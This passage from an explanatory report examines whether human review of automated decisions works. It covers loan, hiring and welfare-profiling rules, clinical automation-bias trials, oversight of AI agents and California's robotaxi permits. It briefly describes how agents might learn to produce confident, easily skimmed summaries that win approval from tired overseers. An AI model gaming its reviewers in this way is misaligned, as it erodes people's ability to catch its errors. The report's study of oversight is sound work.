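Under the GDPR, the first bank has made a solely automated decision. It needs one of the three legal grounds, and the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. If the score had come from an outside agency, the SCHUFA ruling would apply to the agency too. The second bank can argue that its clerk made the decision, and its records would support this if they showed that clerks regularly depart from the score for good reasons.

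This distinction now matters less for consumer loans in the EU. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a lender's assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. They can ask for an explanation, give their view and request a review. National rules were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. Both banks must therefore give the applicant these rights, whatever role their clerks play.

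California's definition clearly distinguishes the clerks because the first doesn't review other relevant information. But the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, which probably includes most of a bank's loan file. The comparison in the table therefore matters more to a landlord or an employer than to a bank. Federal credit law still requires the bank to give the applicant specific reasons for the refusal, whether a clerk or a computer made the decision.

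### Why a company might add a nominal reviewer

Real review is expensive, which makes exemptions from the rules tempting. Suppose a lender's software recommends 10,000 refusals a month. A clerk who spends 20 seconds on each needs about 56 hours, roughly a third of a full-time job. At ten minutes each, the work takes about 1,670 hours, or around eleven clerks. If a regulator accepts the 20-second review as human involvement, the lender can avoid notices, opt-outs and appeals by paying one part-time employee.

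The lender may hire careful reviewers and then, without intending any evasion, raise their targets as applications increase. In the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that workplaces penalise the person whom the AI Act requires to be able to override the system. A clerk who follows the score meets the target and seldom has to justify a decision, while one who overrides it works more slowly and takes the blame if the borrower defaults. McClune also recalls a report that several OpenAI contractors who graded its models' answers lost their jobs for getting AI to do the grading. The anecdote concerns a different kind of work, but it illustrates what people may do when they have too many outputs to review.

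A nominal reviewer can leave the applicant worse off than no reviewer, because the applicant gets the same decision but the lender no longer has to disclose that it was automated or offer an appeal. Canada's directive avoids this problem because a department gains no exemption by adding an officer, although it could still appoint one who does little.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated hiring or promotion tool to commission a yearly independent bias audit of it, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion, and companies judge for themselves whether it applies to them.

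The city's rules define this phrase narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. For example, a tool is covered if the employer gives its score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each. If the employer weights all three equally, the tool isn't covered, although its score may still decide who gets the job. Most recruiters don't use explicit weights, so the employer has to judge how much its staff rely on the tool, and outsiders can't see how the employer reached that judgement.

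Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law from a job applicant's position. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13, under 5% in each case. This doesn't show that the others broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring its duties. The paper calls this "null compliance".

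Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The ratio compares one group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to conclude that the law did not cover them and leave their audits unpublished. We therefore can't judge from the published audits how hiring tools perform in general.

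In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the right department.

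The comptroller found weak enforcement, which more staff and better procedures could improve. Wright and colleagues found a fault in the law's design, because when an employer discloses nothing, even a diligent inspector can't tell whether it has a covered tool. A duty to register tools that employers consider exempt, similar to the duty in the AI Act, would give inspectors a list of tools to check.

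### The case for thresholds

Lawmakers have good reasons not to regulate every tool that influences a decision. A spreadsheet that adds up a loan applicant's income influences the lender's decision, as does a program that sorts the applicant's documents. If both needed a bias audit, many harmless tools would become more expensive, and regulators would have less time for dangerous ones. California's rules exclude calculators and spreadsheets unless they replace human decision-making. The AI Act's exception for procedural tasks has a similar purpose.

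Thresholds that exempt human decisions from the rules on automated decisions can also keep a person answerable. When a clerk has really decided, the applicant can ask that clerk for reasons and supply missing facts, such as a pay rise that wasn't in the software's data. The exemption also gives companies a reason to employ competent reviewers and allow them enough time, provided that the regulator refuses it to companies whose reviewers are nominal.

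Naming a person is not enough to achieve this. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that a person in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures of a system they could not understand. It is fairer to direct a complaint at the company that chose the software and set the targets than at a clerk who saw only a score and had 20 seconds to decide.

The argument for exempting minor tools is stronger than the argument for exempting consequential tools that have a human reviewer. A regulator can tell from a tool's design whether its task is minor, but a reviewer's diligence varies between offices and can decline after an inspection. The AI Act's task-based exemptions are therefore easier to enforce, although they give a bank with excellent reviewers the same classification as a bank with none.

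### What makes involvement meaningful

Where human involvement exempts a system from a rule, regulators have tried to define involvement so that a signature isn't enough. European data protection authorities did so in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating" human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automated profiles without influencing the result doesn't count as involvement.

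The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The European Commission uses a comparable standard for the "proper" human review that the AI Act requires of systems that check past decisions. The reviewer must re-examine the material behind the original decision as well as the system's comment on it, and the system should give details of any discrepancy it flags.

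These tests set largely similar requirements for authority, competence and information, but they cover time, the fourth part of the definition used here, less fully. Neither the European guidelines nor California's rules set a minimum time per case, understandably, since an obvious case may need one minute and a complicated one an hour. The FDA's treatment of time-critical advice is the clearest recognition that a qualified person with full authority may still lack the time to review anything.

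Courts can enforce these tests by requiring evidence of what reviewers did. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had made the decisions, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement had been much more than symbolic, and applied Article 22.

The European guidelines advise organisations to record how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage. A lender could also record what each clerk opened, how long they spent on each file and how often they overrode the score. Rarely overriding the score would not prove that a clerk was careless, since the software might be right. But if a clerk spent 20 seconds on a file and never opened the applicant's bank statements, the lender can hardly claim that the clerk considered all the relevant data.

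## Does a person in the loop catch the errors?

Lawmakers who require human review assume that reviewers will catch a useful share of a system's errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares this assumption with research on how people use algorithms, and concludes that people mostly can't do what the rules require. The paper covers 41 policies, from the GDPR to manuals for risk-scoring tools in US courts. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

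### Green's critique

Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions change little because an official already makes the final decision in most high-stakes cases. Discretion helps only if officials use it well. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. US judges often depart from the advice of risk-scoring tools, but many do so to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations are supposed to make review meaningful, but they can lead people to trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.

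An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, even though checking a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green's other objection is that a promise of human review makes faulty tools look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the court's worries about the tool's accuracy still apply whenever a score changes a sentence, and a score that never does is useless. Human review also gives managers and suppliers someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed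 sloppy detectives, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would require agencies to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval before using the tool. If an agency wouldn't trust a tool without human oversight, it shouldn't rely on oversight to make the tool safe.

Green reports at least one exception, in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. People can therefore catch errors in some circumstances. Green wrote before chatbots entered offices and hospitals, and later research helps identify those circumstances.

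### People, AI, and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which counts as a human in the loop in the grid.

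The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
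| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know better when to trust the AI.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The researchers made only small checks of the agents' work, so the exact figures could change, but the pattern is the same as for older AI.

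By these averages, adding a person to a good AI system does not normally make it more accurate. As AI improves, it will outperform its reviewers on more tasks, and this evidence suggests those are the tasks where reviewers lower combined accuracy most. That doesn't prove organisations should remove their reviewers, because a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster. Where the law forbids the AI to decide alone, a person using the AI should be compared with a person working without it, and by that comparison the AI helps.

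### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Average performance doesn't show how often reviewers catch an error. To measure that, researchers need cases where they know the AI is wrong, and some plant the errors themselves.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% on average for their reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About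 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

A tool can also improve doctors' decisions overall while misleading them in some cases. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions. They answered first without help, then saw an AI tool's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

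In 48 of those decisions, the physician was right at first and the tool was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the tool's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. So physicians thought a source supported 15 of the 17 errors that got past them. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder.

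*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI tool, so the figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice but can't predict error rates in a clinic.

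In a pathology experiment, experts seldom changed their minds. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments of whether a measurement was above or below a threshold. Experts changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of them, giving up a correct answer 38 times and correcting a wrong one 29 times.

Wrong advice from people can do similar damage. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate under either label. So replacing the AI with a colleague might not solve the problem if the reviewer saw the colleague's opinion first.

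Some reviewers are good at catching errors. In a randomised trial in cardiology, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of an AI model's responses. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists who oversaw the model usually noticed them, and their assessments with its help contained fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as when the model assumed a patient's sex, which a doctor can check in the file.

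Clinicians can also reject advice they should have taken. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of a model that issued red alerts when it classified something in a clinician's notes as incorrect or harmful. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 outputs behind these alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 72% of the cases. Training hospital staff to distrust AI could therefore lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

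### Clerks who rarely said no

Poland's job centres provide a record of several years of ordinary use, unlike experiments, which put people in unusual conditions for an hour or two. From 2014, a scoring system used 24 pieces of data to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. About 30% received the third profile, for which job centres offered little. The system was officially advisory, and a clerk could change any result.

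Clerks overrode the system in just under one case in 100, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked the time to consider each decision in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

Excessive trust in the computer doesn't explain this well. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, which draws on interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) also found clerks who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, partly because of policy and how their offices worked. Some quietly worked around the system instead. For example, a clerk could change someone's profile by recording a slightly different answer in the computer-based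 interview, and no override would appear in the statistics.

A low override rate may therefore reflect fear or hidden workarounds, as well as a good system or careless reviewers. In Poland, nobody knows how many profiles clerks should have changed, but the country's audit office found that the scoring could discriminate, and that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to receive the third profile. Pressure from outside the job centres ended the system. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have decided which data the system used, and the government then decided to scrap it by December 2019. This fits Green's view that institutions can correct a faulty tool when its operators can't.

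### One radiologist or two

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. The Mammography Screening with AI (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI. In the AI group, software first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10, then one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, The ASCO Post reports.

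The trial's final results appeared in *The Lancet* on 31 January 2026. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. They include cancers that the radiologists missed. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The researchers designed the trial to test whether screening with AI was no worse than screening without it, and they found that it was no worse. The headline figure of 12% fewer interval cancers is less certain, because a difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance.

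Radiologists using AI also found 29% more cancers without more false positives, and they had 44% less reading to do. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that fewer of the interval cancers were advanced or aggressive.

The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show which part made the difference, but its design avoided several of the problems described above. The score mainly determined how much attention each scan received. A radiologist still read every scan, so if the software gave a low score to a scan with a tumour, the woman lost only the second reading. Radiologists could look for the tumour in the image itself, whereas a loan clerk may see only a score. Because the software removed so many second readings, the hospital could add AI without adding to radiologists' workload.

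MASAI shows that a screening programme can use AI to direct experts' attention without missing more cancers, but it doesn't report how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes. An employer can't cite it to justify asking a tired recruiter to approve an AI system's rankings.

### Overseeing an agent all day

A radiologist makes a limited number of judgements about each scan, but someone overseeing an AI agent may have to approve its actions again and again, while it produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this makes people worse at oversight, because they develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

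Overseers may also lose skills over months. Someone who no longer writes code gets out of practice, but needs that skill most when the agent fails in an unusual way. Newcomers may never acquire it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could also affect the agents. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing more of them, which makes the next user's review even more superficial. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position and report no experiment that tests the whole cycle.

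The paper's suggested remedies include limiting approval requests to actions that need human judgement, so that reviewers get fewer of them, and giving reviewers breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. It also suggests "canaries", which are known errors that an organisation plants in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. Canaries seem especially useful because they measure how many errors a reviewer catches, which an override rate can't do. The organisation must make sure that the planted errors never take effect. The paper acknowledges that tracking reviewers in such ways is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse the results.

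One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already under way. This difference makes the user's task harder, but only long-term studies could show how far people adapt.

The small study by Faas and colleagues, described earlier, shows how reviewers' motivation can fade over three months. Tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations called the work tiring, boring and tedious. They doubted that it made any difference, and mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings. The study didn't count the errors they caught.

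In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface and revised the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' comments. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. These made the work more varied and sociable, but the tutors still couldn't tell whether their comments mattered. They also gave contradictory feedback, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. One tutor saw a problem in one conversation and "the opposite" in another. Better software can't fix that, because someone in charge has to define an error before reviewers can catch it consistently.

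### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, says that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The evidence above suggests four practical conditions: time, independent information, errors that a person can recognise, and authority to refuse.

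The Polish clerks lacked time, and in the pathology experiment time pressure made the harmful changes of mind more serious, though no more frequent. But time alone isn't enough to catch the errors. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

Independent information is evidence that doesn't come from the system under review. The sources cited in the dermatology study weren't independent, because the tool that gave the wrong answer had also chosen them. Reviewers can protect themselves to some extent by forming their own opinion first, but the physicians in that study did so and still abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the tool.

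A warning from a source other than the AI system can help people catch its errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating that the researchers calculated from the ratings of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all the models make the same mistake, though, the light will wrongly show green.

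People can easily recognise some errors, but others are nearly impossible to spot. A cardiologist can check an invented finding against the scan, and a loan clerk can spot a wrong income figure. But the clerk can't see that the software has misjudged whether an applicant will repay, and if the bank refuses the loan, nobody will ever find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. In such cases an organisation learns more from testing the system on many past cases than from asking clerks to inspect cases one at a time.

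Reviewers need both the formal authority to override a system and the freedom to use it. Polish clerks were formally allowed to change a profile, but their supervisors made doing so risky. An inspector could ask to see recent overrides and find out what happened to the people who made them.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Organisations partly control these conditions.

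### How many errors get through

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 30% of the errors. The reviewer stops six and approves the other 14, which then take effect. A rate of 30% is plausible, since the dermatology physicians resisted only 35% of the wrong answers that seemed to have a supporting source.

Suppose also that each review takes four minutes at €30 an hour. Each review then costs €2, and reviewing everything costs €2,000. The next table varies the number of errors and the share the reviewer catches.

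| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors missed | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 1.4 | €3,333 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | €1,111 |
| 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 | €333 |
| 20 | 65% | 13 | 7 | €154 |
| 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 | €111 |
| 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 | €33 |
| 200 | 90% | 180 | 20 | €11 |

Review is worth its cost if an average error does more harm than the amount in the last column. With 20 errors, even the reviewer who catches 30% of them is probably worth paying to check mortgage refusals, but not to check how software sorts routine email. With 200 errors, review looks cheap, but the same reviewer misses 140 of them, so the organisation should repair the system or stop using it. With only two errors, review makes sense if a mistake could kill someone or ruin them financially, though reviewers will find it hard to stay alert for errors that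 occur once in 500 cases.

The table assumes that reviewers never make a correct output wrong. If the reviewer who catches 30% of errors also wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct outputs, they remove six errors but add about ten, raising the total from 20 to about 24. With 20 initial errors, this reviewer adds more errors than they remove if they wrongly change more than about one in 160 correct outputs. With two initial errors, the threshold is about one in 1,700. This may help explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that people lowered the accuracy of AI systems that were better than they were.

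An organisation can often catch more errors by concentrating the same review hours on the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose that a risk score flags 100 of 1,000 outputs, and that these contain 15 of the 20 errors. If the reviewer spends 40 minutes on each flagged output and catches 80% of their errors, 12 errors are stopped instead of six. But the other 900 outputs take effect without anyone's approval, so they count as autonomous in the grid. If the score is no better than chance, the flagged outputs will contain only about two errors, and the reviewer will catch fewer than by skimming everything. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, which limited that risk.

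## What oversight do autonomous systems in real use need?

A clerk who approves each loan decision checks it, knows that it happened, can refuse it and can answer for it afterwards. When a system acts without approval, the companies that build and run it have to cover these tasks in other ways. Rules for cars, weapons, software agents and medical devices draw on much the same safeguards:

- evidence before release that the system performs well enough;
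- a bounded domain, meaning the places, conditions or tasks for which that evidence holds;
- monitoring while the system runs;
- a way to stop or restrict it;
- reports of incidents to someone outside the company;
- a named party that must pay for harm.

These safeguards make errors rarer and limit how often the same one recurs, whereas a good reviewer can stop a particular error before it takes effect. The safeguards also depend on each other. Test results mean little without a defined domain, because a car's record in dry weather is poor evidence of how it handles snow. Similarly, a stop button only helps if someone knows when to press it.

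### Three permits for self-driving cars

California's rules for self-driving cars match the grid most closely. A company needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test a car with a driver inside, another to test it without one, and a third to deploy it. In April 2026, the DMV adopted amended rules that also allow heavy trucks, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

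The permits cover only systems at SAE Levels 3 to 5, which can drive without constant human monitoring. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, having a test driver in such a car doesn't change how it is classified. A Level 2 driver-assistance system needs none of the three permits, although the grid counts it as autonomous. California therefore classifies cars by what the system is designed to do alone, and leaves driver assistance to the ordinary rules for cars and drivers.

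All three permits cover operation that counts as autonomous under the grid. Even the test driver is only on the loop, watching the road and ready to take over immediately.

California distinguishes testing from deployment mostly by who uses the car and whether anyone pays. In testing, the company's own staff or contractors operate the car to assess the system. Members of the public may ride along, but the company can't charge them or anyone else for the ride. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, selling or leasing the cars or charging for rides is deployment. This is closer to the release test described earlier than to the exposure test, because a driverless car poses the same risk to its passenger and to a cyclist beside it whether or not the passenger pays. California compensates by regulating road tests almost as heavily as commercial use.

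| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Driverless deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-road miles needed first | None, but the company must test under controlled conditions | 50,000 with a driver | Another 50,000 without a driver |
| The same for heavy trucks | None | 500,000 | Another 500,000 |
| People who can intervene | A trained test driver in the driver's seat | Remote staff | Remote staff |
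| Insurance or equivalent | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Paid rides | No | No | Yes, if a second regulator agrees |
| Regular reports | Monthly: miles, system failures, hard braking | Monthly: miles, stranded cars, hard braking | Quarterly: miles, stranded cars |
| Length of permit | Two years | Two years | Until the DMV withdraws it or the company gives it up |

A Level 3 car, which still needs someone in the driver's seat, skips the driverless stage and can move to deployment after 50,000 miles with a test driver. Truck companies must drive 500,000 miles at each stage, but they can drive up to 400,000 of those in other states if they supply the reports that California requires.

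### What moves a company to the next stage

A company that wants to remove the test driver sends the DMV its record of miles, collisions, hard braking and system failures. It must certify that the car meets Level 4 or 5, explain how the car reaches a safe stop when something fails, and tell local authorities where and when it will test. It also needs a plan that shows police and firefighters how to approach the car, disable it and get passengers out.

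At every stage the company submits a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk of injury. It covers likely hazards, test methods, cybersecurity and how the company investigates incidents. For driverless cars it must also cover remote assistance, including the average and longest delays in the connection. The DMV can ask outside experts to review the safety case.

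The rules don't define "unreasonable risk", which gives the DMV wide discretion over permits, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. A fixed limit on crash rates would be more predictable for companies, but a car that never hit anyone and regularly blocked ambulances could meet that limit. Under the vaguer standard, the DMV can refuse a permit for such a car.

Meeting the mileage requirement is only weak evidence that a system is safe. If human drivers have an injury crash every 500,000 miles on average, and a new system has one every 125,000 miles, four times as often, the system would still have about a two-in-three chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Driving that far can reveal frequent problems, such as braking hard for shadows or repeatedly failing at a certain kind of junction. A company that reaches 50,000 miles has shown that its car isn't obviously bad,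 but it still needs the safety case to show that the car is safe.

### Where the car may drive and who can help it

A company must specify the car's operational design domain, meaning the conditions the system is designed to work in, such as certain roads, speeds, hours and weather. To deploy the car, it must certify that the car can't drive itself outside the approved area. To later add a type of road or a new city, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the company needs new approval and normally another 25,000 test miles.

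Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has extended its domain in this way. CBS News reports that in Southern California, Waymo could at first operate mainly within the Los Angeles city limits. In November 2025 the DMV approved a larger area that included San Diego and Sacramento. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the company then asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services separately from the DMV, to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The law firm Covington (2026) says the DMV's new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged.

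People still support driverless cars remotely. A remote driver steers or brakes the car in real time. A remote assistant only gives the car information or a new goal, for example by confirming that it can go round a parked lorry, while the car drives itself. In California, remote drivers need a special permit and three years with a valid licence, while assistants need only a licence and the company's training. The state's DMV originally proposed permits for both, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The lighter rule for assistants is reasonable if the car checks their advice against its own sensors, but bad advice could still send the car somewhere it shouldn't go.

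Both kinds of remote worker must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop, and the company must continuously monitor each car's status and connection. But an assistant who responds when a car signals for help isn't watching each manoeuvre, so the human is out of the loop for most of a trip. The rules leave each company to explain how it decides on the number of assistants. That number matters most when many cars get stuck at once, as they might in a power cut.

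Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. If officials declare an area off limits, for example because of a fire, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

### What the state learns

California used to ask companies to report disengagements, meaning times when a test driver or the system ended automated driving. The number was hard to interpret, because a cautious driver takes over more often than a reckless one. Under the new rules, companies instead report takeovers made in response to a system failure. The California DMV reports that commenters supported this change. The new measure reflects the technology better, but each company now has to judge which takeovers were responses to a failure.

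Companies also report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it. They must save the sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision and keep it for three years. Police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the company, which has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent.

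After deployment, the regular reports become less frequent and the DMV no longer requires the hard-braking report. Less reporting suits a mature system, but fleets also grow after deployment. A fault that appeared once a month in a test fleet of 50 cars would appear about 20 times a month in a fleet of 1,000, so it could occur dozens of times before a quarterly report reached the DMV.

Reports also depend on the company's honesty. In October 2023, another driver's car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let it keep testing with a driver, which in effect moved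 the company back two stages.

### Waymo's freeway ban

The DMV can respond to a danger without suspending a permit, by shrinking a fleet, closing certain roads to it, limiting its hours or requiring a person in each car. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the restrictions apply in the meantime.

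Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis in June 2026 after at least 13 had driven into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator found the cars could speed into a closed area because they missed the closure signs or prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo had already limited its freeway driving in May while it worked on the software.

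The problem continued after the repair. In the autumn, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

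Waymo told Paoletto that the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV therefore acted on a pattern of near misses, which monitoring is meant to catch. It let Waymo keep operating on ordinary streets, where the evidence of danger was weaker. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets, which California's order didn't cover. Five of Waymo's 13 operating areas had freeway service, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

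The checks before release worked less well in this case. Construction zones are an ordinary part of freeway driving, yet neither the test miles nor the company's safety argument kept cars with this fault off the road, and the recall didn't fix it. A regulator that had relied on entry requirements alone would have had no good way to respond in November.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

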